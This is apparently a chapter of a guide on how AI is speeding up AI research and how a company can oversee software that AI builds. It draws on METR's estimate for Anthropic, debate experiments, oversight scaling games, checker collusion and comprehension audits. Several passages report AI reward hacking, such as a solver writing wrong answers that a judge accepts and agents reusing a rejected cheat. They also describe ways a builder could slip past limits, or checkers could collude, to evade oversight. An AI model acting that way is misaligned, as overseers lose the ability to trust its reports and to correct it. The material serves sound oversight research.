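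Progress can also be fast when R is below 1. In the basic model, more computers and staff speed up research without changing R. R may also rise above 1 temporarily, then fall as the easier discoveries run out, until a new approach makes more easy discoveries possible.

In this model, human oversight lowers χ when reviewers reject faulty work, and lengthens the cycle when reviews are slow. But Burtsev points out that χ can be high even with a lot of human participation, as long as people assess and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous process can have a low χ if most of its output fails the tests.

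Measuring R at one company may not be enough. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 at the same company and, through published papers or shared tools, 0.4 at its competitor. Each company would measure its own R as 0.7, but R for the two together is 1.1.

The model assumes that a single number can represent research ability, and its scenarios assume a ceiling that research gets close to but cannot pass without a new method. No one has direct estimates of a, χ or σ. To estimate a, researchers would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effects of more computing, more staff and new ideas, all of which are increasing together. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different possibilities. Changing a from 0.5 to 15 shortened the time between his thresholds for human-level and superhuman AI from 53 years to less than six months.

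*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) expects obstacles to slow any such process eventually, as they do in other finite systems, but says it is unknown when. It recommends tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which would cost little and could greatly improve forecasts.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, attempted such tracking in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

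Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence for them is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
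| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. AP (2026) described the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That description is broader than the evidence supports, because most of the benchmarks have clear answers, unlike much real work.

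METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. That is better than removing evidence without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of material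 they cannot see.

Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Progress in AI comes from both more training compute and better methods. If AI doubled the overall pace by improving only the methods, the methods would have to advance perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work would have to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find. That estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

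Kwa, also writing for METR, reached a much lower figure based on the amount of code produced. If engineers once spent half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, a standard economic formula gives an increase in research output of √8, or about 2.8 times. Allowing for less valuable code lowers this to about 2.5. If AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the figure is about 2. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Kwa's estimate of 2 is lower than the estimate of 10 for the same company partly because Kwa assumed no speed-up outside coding and used code figures from earlier in the year.

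METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both note that a naive extrapolation gives dramatic results within about a year. The extrapolation assumes that each gain increases the next, but a doubling of the pace doesn't establish this, because it could happen with R above or below 1. Repeating METR's measurement every few months would provide more evidence, especially if the share due to AI could be estimated separately each time.

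Impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

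METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model. Its distrust of surveys had a basis in an earlier METR experiment, in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The two organisations also disagreed about the models of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster research. A threshold is less useful if people can argue for months about whether a model has crossed it. The retailer should therefore choose triggers that its staff can check by counting.

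### A routine for the refund service

How much checking a change needs depends mostly on which part of the service it affects:

| Change | Example | What has to happen before customers are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored in a fixed format | Customers call one of the kettles "the Aurora" | Nothing, but the software logs the new entry |
| Free-text notes and instructions | A warning about copied photographs | The old and new versions decide the same 500 recent requests, and staff read every decision that differs |
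| Code | A faster order search | An engineer reads the change, and the service repeats the acceptance tests up to the unseen requests |
| Weights | A retrained fraud detector | The service repeats the whole acceptance procedure, including the release to a few customers |
| Evaluator | A corrected answer to a test case | A person makes the change and scores the current and original versions again |

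The service may freely add facts such as a product's nickname because they can do little harm. Free-text notes need a check because they can work like rules, as the note about dishonest customers did. Format is a better basis than subject for deciding which entries need a check, because software can enforce a rule based on format.

The retailer should retest the service after events such as a new refund policy, a product recall or an update to the model it rents, even if its staff haven't touched the service. It should also retest if any customer group's weekly refusals jump by more than a fifth, unless the group is so small that chance could easily explain the jump. It could also retest after every 50 free changes, in case their effects add up.

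To *freeze* a version, the retailer saves everything that determines how it behaves: the code, instructions, notes, settings, permissions and the exact version of each model. The notes are easy to forget. If staff restore January's code but keep June's notes, the service may go on refusing the same people. Vaid's agents likewise kept copying a cheat that remained visible after a reviewer rejected it.

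The retailer can't save a copy of a model that it only rents. It needs the AI company to agree to keep the approved version available for a set period and to give notice before withdrawing it. When the period ends, the retailer has to test a replacement, and until it has done so, it can't count on restoring anything that used the old model.

Staff should practise restoring an earlier version before they need to. OpenAI took about a day to bring back the earlier GPT-4o. If the refund service were down for a day, support staff could handle 200 of the 2,000 requests, leaving 1,800 customers waiting. If restoring the earlier version took ten minutes, only about 14 requests would arrive in the meantime.

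Restoring the old version doesn't correct decisions that the faulty one has already made. If staff find a fault after three days, the service will have decided about 6,000 requests, about 120 of them from customers without receipts. The log should record which version made each decision, so that staff can find the people affected and reopen their cases.

Sudden faults are easier to notice than slow drift. Suppose the service refuses 10% of customers who have no receipt in its first week, and the rate then rises by one percentage point a week. With about 280 such customers a week, refusals go from 28 to about 31 in the second week. Chance often changes the number by five, so nobody would notice the rise. Ten weeks after the start, the service refuses 56 of these customers a week, but the overall refusal rate has risen by only 0.2 percentage points because they make few of the requests.

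Staff can easily see the increase by comparing the latest week with the first, but would barely notice it by comparing each week with the one before. Once a month, the retailer should also run the frozen original and the current version on the same 500 new requests, with extra cases from customers without receipts. If the two disagree on 25 requests, staff need to read only those 25, plus a few others chosen at random in case both versions make the same mistake. Sometimes the current version will be right, for example because it has information about a recall.

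Asking support staff whether the service has become harsher is worthwhile, but it can't replace the comparison. If two out of ten say yes, five say no and three don't answer, the result is two out of the seven who answered, and each of the ten has seen only a fraction of the cases.

In this example, the cause is 30 notes that the service wrote about individual false claims. Each note was accurate, and each passed its check because a random set of 500 requests contains only about ten without receipts. Together, the notes made the service treat anyone who could not find a receipt as suspect. Staff restore January's notes, add back the product nicknames, and start reopening the refused requests.

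## Reviewing more work than people can read

The retailer's engineer can read about 200 lines of code an hour with full attention. On a day when the builder writes 6,000 lines, she would need 30 hours to read them all, though she could understand any one of them. The fraud detector's decisions are hard to check even one at a time. It rejected a claim because of some combination of forty facts about the order, and she could study that decision for a week without learning whether it was right.

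Adding reviewers or making fewer changes would solve the problem of too much output, but not the problem of output that is too hard to judge, because ten people who can't assess the detector are no better than one. *Scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, has mostly dealt with the second problem. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of work could overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

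### More code and fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public software projects, most belonging to AI developers. Programmers on these projects propose changes, and their colleagues can comment on individual lines before someone accepts them. The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026 |
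|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, changes with traces of AI use | No such changes found | 1.44 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, other changes | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Share reviewed by a person, changes with traces of AI use | No such changes found | 71% |
| Share reviewed by a person, other changes | About 78% | 79% |

Review comments per line of code fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. A person still reviewed nearly 80% of ordinary changes, so a company that tracked only this share would have missed the fall. The fall could have happened without reviewers putting in less effort, because the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as before. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its old level.

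The table's "other" changes also include an unknown amount of AI-written code, because many AI tools leave no trace. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes comes mainly from a few busy projects, and the difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The lowest rates were for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026, though the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout that period.

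Private companies face the same pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

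The company coped mainly by shifting reviews to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% before the order to 21% by the end, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

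### Losing the knowledge that review depends on

Reviewers learn a system partly by working on it, so people who let AI write the code may later be unable to check it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library they hadn't used before. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

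The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished significantly faster. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

Scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything averaged 39%, those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. Each group had only a handful of people, so the exact scores are unreliable. The experiment also measured what people failed to learn in one sitting with an older model, and experienced engineers may keep their existing skills for longer. But a builder regularly brings in parts that nobody at the retailer has used before. If the engineer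 never learns how the new order search works, she will have no basis for doubting it in March.

Trust can weaken a review even when the reviewer knows enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes simulated reviews of drafted briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, all 40 reviews included a lookup. When they gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Every review that included a lookup of the relevant line corrected the mistake, so errors were missed only when that line wasn't checked. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs.

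The retailer's builder could produce the same effect by doing well for a few months. To check whether the engineer is still looking for faults, a colleague could tell her that some will be planted from time to time, then plant ten among the builder's changes and count how many she catches. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a score of nine out of ten would probably overstate the share of natural faults she catches.

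### Giving the reviewer some help

An AI system can write a *critique*, a list of suspected faults with the evidence for each. The engineer might take a day to discover that the refund service rejects customers who pay with gift cards. If the critique includes the line of code and three old requests that show the fault, she can confirm it in five minutes.

Critiques already find faults that people miss. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, and an engineer who gets forty of them a day will stop reading the critiques.

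*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. About 82% of the criticisms that only an AI reviewer raised were correct. Three AI reviewers picked out most of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made only about half of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. An AI reviewer is therefore a useful addition to a human panel, but a second and third add much less.

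Another way to help reviewers is to split a hard question into parts they can check. The engineer cannot say whether the fraud detector is fair, but she can find out whether it uses postcodes, whether it rejects honest customers more often when they have no receipts, and whether it gives the same verdict when a claim is reworded. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to disputes between AI systems. The systems work together to reduce their dispute to the simpler points it depends on, and weaker judges did better with this help.

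Splitting works best where each part has a right answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for scoring an AI system's work step by step comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that much open-ended work has no such answers. Somebody also has to choose the parts, and they may miss a problem. All three answers about the fraud detector could be reassuring even if it rejects people for having recently moved house.

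*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats this kind of help at successive levels of difficulty. At the retailer it might go like this:

1. Staff rate simple pieces of work, such as whether a reply states the refund policy correctly. The company trains an approval model on the ratings, and uses it to train an assistant that checks replies.
2. Staff use that assistant, and others like it, to rate something harder, such as a whole day of the refund service's decisions. These ratings train a better approval model and a better assistant.
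3. Staff use the better assistants to rate work that they could not have judged alone, such as the builder's plan for a new fraud detector.

People use their own judgement at every level, but they depend more on the assistants at higher levels. A fault at the lowest level can pass to the highest, and small errors add up from level to level.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system tells the engineer that the fraud detector treats all customers alike. Its opponent only has to find two claims that are identical except for the customer's surname but get different verdicts. The engineer can check them herself without understanding the detector.

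### Judging a more capable system

These methods are only useful if they go on working when the system under review is more capable than the reviewer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where the weaker side's chance of winning is:

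1 / [1 + 10^(rating gap / 400)]

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker side about a 9% chance of winning. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers measured how quickly each side improved at the game as its general rating rose. They fitted curves to these measurements and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

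| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping, in a story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates for all four games fell further as the gap widened.

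The estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Engels and colleagues found that several stages helped in some games, but a single stage was best in games where the opponent had the advantage.

These games differ from a real review in many ways. The researchers had to instruct the models to deceive, and the planted faults would often have been obvious to a person. In the programming game, the stronger models won more often because they more often managed to plant a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better. The results are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than they are of how often it would fail at the retailer.

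Two newer experiments on debate are more encouraging, at least about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people on technical subjects that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

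Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a statement the researchers had assigned to it, did not improve. When groups of people read a debate and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models knew more about the subjects than the people did, so debate had less to correct. When copies of the same model discussed a case as a panel, a correct minority adopted the majority's answer more often than an incorrect one did, even when the correct minority was more confident.

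In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the answers. Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected an answer. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

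With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy then held steady, which matters more than the small gain at the peak because a company without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

It worked only because the critic was limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge, which was biased towards length, sided with it almost every time. The retailer's engineer may likewise give way to a critique because it runs to nine pages. A word limit helps, but it rules out objections that need more room.

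### Collusion and shared mistakes

AI systems that check one another might cooperate to deceive the people relying on them. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by training the checkers in different ways, giving them no shared memory or private way to communicate, and rewarding each one for exposing faults in another's work. Collusion requires each system to expect the others to keep quiet. These rewards give each checker a reason to report faults, and a single honest report is enough to alert a person.

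Having more checkers strengthens Drexler's case. If nine checkers each have an 80% chance of staying silent about a fault, the chance that all nine do so is 0.8^9, or about 13%. This assumes that the checkers behave independently. Nine copies of one model would probably all do the same thing, even without communicating. Drexler's conditions are therefore hard to meet while a few families of models do most of the work.

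A more ordinary danger is that honest checkers make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The usual formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

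The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, though independent judges would almost never all fail together. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes AI judges checking product data for online shops, gives a similar figure, with 21 judges worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it is worth far fewer votes than it has judges.

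Choosing checkers from different companies helps less than one might expect. The chance that two checkers both miss a fault is:

p₁ × p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first checker misses a share p₁ of faults and the second a share p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that accept the same false claim. In one of their tests, which read the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With invented miss rates, the formula gives:

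| Each checker misses | Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 20 |

Switching families catches 9 more faults in this example, while halving the miss rate catches 22 more. The measured benefit of switching was even smaller. Both checkers accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The retailer should therefore choose the most accurate checkers available and treat a difference in family as a small bonus.

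*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. More capable checkers will miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults they miss may be missed by every checker.

The engineer can find some of the mistakes her checkers share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two models that accept both share an error. The engineer could ask her checkers whether a change ever refuses customers without receipts, and separately whether it never does. Two checkers that answer yes to both have not understood the change. This method misses every case in which both checkers consistently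 give the wrong answer, and training a model to be consistent makes such cases more common.

### Examining the people

When AI systems do most of the checking, a company needs a way to find out whether anyone there still understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose the *comprehension audit*, in which an independent examiner questions the people responsible for a piece of AI research. The examiner looks for gaps in the team's knowledge, rather than faults in what it made, as a code audit would.

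The auditors work inside the laboratory for months, following its projects as they develop. They choose pieces of work that are important or new, or that show warning signs such as a sharp fall in review comments. They also choose some at random so that results are comparable over time. One piece of work may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI wrote.

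The auditors read the code, plans and results before telling the team about the meeting. They give short notice so that the team has little time to cram, and the meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but they have to answer from their own understanding. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on the answers. They want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so anyone who learned an answer afterwards is supposed to say so.

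No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer for each important part. The team also doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that well.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately for every part examined | The auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or a colleague who knew it has left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
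| Failure | Nobody understands something important | The team stops releasing anything that depends on the work until the auditors have checked the remedy |

A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company is not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they do not know.

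Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with an invented team whose software tries many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see the code that does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median score from the finished runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. Colleagues had reviewed all the team's changes, and all the automated tests had passed.

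In a second invented case, an engineer cannot explain a strange test result and wrongly assumes that a normal second run settles the matter. The audit tests whether people understand their work, and people who do can still be wrong about it. The team passes, with advice to be more careful, because the engineer knows exactly what was done and what is still unknown.

### How many audits a company needs

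Suppose nobody properly understands a fraction f of a company's projects, and the auditors examine n of them at random. As in the acceptance tests, the chance that none of them reveals a failure is (1 − f)^n, so the chance D of finding at least one is:

D = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Moving the 1 and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(1 − D), and therefore:

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

If the failure rate is 10%, the company needs 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9). If the rate is 1%, it needs 230 audits (ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229.1).

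| Share of projects nobody understands | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they are likely to miss a single neglected project. Auditors who follow warning signs may find rarer failures sooner, but they can't use the formula to estimate how common those failures are.

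The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they miss one in five, a true rate of 10% looks like 8%, and the number of audits needed rises from 22 to 28. The formula also assumes a large number of projects. A company with only 40 projects, 4 of which nobody understands, has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 4 after 17 audits, because each audit of a sound project leaves fewer sound ones to choose from.

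### Objections to the audits

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, so there is no evidence that the grades measure understanding. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of 22 audits with no binding consequences, in which two auditors grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that a trial with no failures would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work or the examination might be too easy.

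The trial's estimated workload is about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the laboratory's staff, excluding training and access to the company's systems. Two auditors would need about three months, which is a small effort for a company spending billions on computing. But at the same pace, 230 audits would take them more than two years, and the systems they examined first would be long out of date.

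Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. An auditor on the company's staff may face pressure when a failed audit would delay a release, and an outside auditor may depend on the company for fees or continued access. The strongest remedy is a rule that requires the audits and doesn't let the company choose the auditor. But few people are qualified to audit this kind of research, only a handful of laboratories could hire them, and a laboratory in close competition with others has reasons to press for an easier audit.

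### Whether people need to read the code at all

Some developers think people should stop trying to keep up with the volume of work to review. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption in which people first review only the exceptions and then mostly steer by stating what they want. He placed Anthropic at the first of these stages and moving towards the second. On this view, human reading was never very reliable, and AI reviewers, unlike people, are improving quickly.

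He and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. As AI took over much of the reviewing, the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These figures should have got worse if human reading had been catching many serious faults.

They might also have stayed flat because developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault soon and traces it to that change. A rule that refuses customers without receipts might go unnoticed, because it crashes nothing and the people it harms cannot see the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people should keep their understanding until someone makes a strong case that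 AI review is safe without it.

A company can decide what to review partly by counting faults. *Counting the Bandages* recommends skipping a type of review only after enough checks without a fault show that faults are too rare to justify the effort. Suppose the engineer spends 30 minutes reviewing each change to the layout of an internal report, and a fault there takes 600 minutes to fix. The review then takes more time than it saves if fewer than 1 change in 20 is faulty. By the arithmetic used for the acceptance tests, showing that faults are this rare takes 60 checks in a row without one. She can then reasonably leave such changes to an AI reviewer and look at a few at random.

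Finding and repaying everyone affected by a faulty refund rule might take the equivalent of 10,000 minutes. By the same calculation, she would need about 1,000 clean checks. That would take 12 weeks even if all 12 of the builder's daily changes concerned refunds and she read every one. If the AI company releases a new version of the builder in the ninth week, she has to start counting again.

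## Which decisions need human sign-off

The retailer's builder makes about 4,400 changes a year, too many for people to study them all, so someone has to choose which decisions need *sign-off*, meaning a named person must agree before they take effect. The refund service already has a rule for single cases. It asks a person when the chance of disapproval times the harm is greater than the burden of asking. That rule needs a good estimate of the chance, and decisions about the builder itself seldom have enough history to provide one. The builder is also a poor source for the estimate when it is the system requesting permission.

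### A test with four conditions

A rough formula shows what makes a wrong decision expensive:

expected loss = p × n × (h × t + u)

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong and n is the number of services it affects. For each affected service, h is the harm per day, t is the number of days before anyone notices, and u is the cost of undoing the damage. Suppose every decision has a 5% chance of being wrong and each human sign-off costs £60 in staff time.

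| Decision | n | h | t | u | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a reply | 1 | £20 | 2 | £100 | £7 |
| Delete the only copy of old order records | 1 | £20 | 2 | £40,000 | £2,002 |
| Change how the tests score refusals | 1 | £20 | 100 | £100 | £105 |
| Let the service pay larger claims | 1 | £2,000 | 2 | £100 | £205 |
| Adopt a new builder that will make 50 services | 50 | £20 | 2 | £100 | £350 |

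Only the reworded reply costs less than the signature would. Each of the other decisions raises a different number in the formula, which gives four conditions. A decision should wait for a person if any of them holds:

1. It is hard to reverse, which raises u.
2. It changes the goal or the evaluator. People notice faults by comparing results with the goal and the tests, so a fault in either can go unnoticed for months, which raises t.
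3. It widens access or resources, which raises h.
4. It creates a new builder, which raises n.

Staff can usually answer these four questions without estimating p, and software can enforce most of the answers. The retailer should compare each request with the last version a person signed. Otherwise the builder could raise the payment limit by 5 pounds a week, and no single increase would look like wider access.

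Whether a decision is hard to reverse depends on who is affected. A retailer can restore last week's software in ten minutes, but this does not undo the harm to a customer who went without forty pounds of food that week. A first release therefore counts as hard to reverse even when the code is easy to replace.

The AI builder must also be unable to change the software that holds a decision until someone signs off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a system able to rewrite itself can also rewrite any safeguard inside the part it can change. The paper recommends a human veto over such changes, regular outside audits, and a veto mechanism that is physically and administratively separate from the system.

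### Who signs, and on what evidence

| Decision | Why it waits | Who signs | Evidence | What can run without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the brief | Sets the goal | The person who answers for the results | Decisions on sample cases, including unusual ones | Drafts and trial designs on copies of old data |
| Changing the tests | Changes the evaluator | Someone who did not direct the builder | Scores for the same versions under the old and new tests | Building against the existing tests |
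| First release | Hard to reverse for the people it affects | The person who answers for the results, once an independent tester has passed it | Results on unseen cases and a practised way back | A trial alongside staff in which only staff decisions count |
| New permissions | Widens access or resources | Whoever is responsible for the money, data or system | What the work cannot do without them, and the worst that could happen with them | Work within the existing permissions |
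| Training a successor model | Creates a new builder | A senior executive and someone outside the company | A written case covering the training, the tests and the faults of the current model | Small experiments on models that will build nothing |
| Restarting after a halt | Gives back access that the halt removed | Someone with no stake in the deadline | The cause, a tested repair and a list of the people affected | Investigation on saved copies |

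A successor model needs human sign-off twice, before the main training run and before the finished model starts building AI services. The first signer cannot know what the training will produce, and by the second decision the company has already spent the money on it. For decisions this large, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a board approve firm limits on an AI system's authority, and that oversight become stricter the more the system speeds up research.

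The retailer does not train successor models, but it does have to decide whether to accept a new version of the builder it rents. Over a year, its decisions might include these:

| Decision at the retailer | Who signs | What they see first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the brief | Head of customer service | The specification's decisions on 50 old requests |
| Count a refusal as correct if the customer does not reply within a week | A second engineer, who should say no | Scores for the original and current versions under both rules |
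| Send 100 requests a day to the service | Head of customer service, after the tester has passed it | No more than one failure in 500 unseen requests, and separate results for 300 customers without receipts |
| Raise the payment limit from 200 to 400 pounds | Finance director | Staff decisions and the service's on 300 claims in that range, and the most it could lose in a day |
| Accept a new version of the builder | The engineer | Test results for a refund service that the new version made from the same brief, and the name of whoever approved the version at the AI company |
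| Restart after the service's own notes made it harsher | A support manager | The notes, the customers it refused because of them, and fresh test results |

Before approving the payment limit, the finance director should check the claims on which the service and staff disagreed, not just the average agreement rate. If they agreed on 290 of the 300 larger claims, the other ten could be overpayments or wrongful refusals. Ten overpayments of 400 pounds would cost the company 4,000 pounds. Ten wrongful refusals would hurt customers, whom the finance director doesn't represent, so someone from support should review those.

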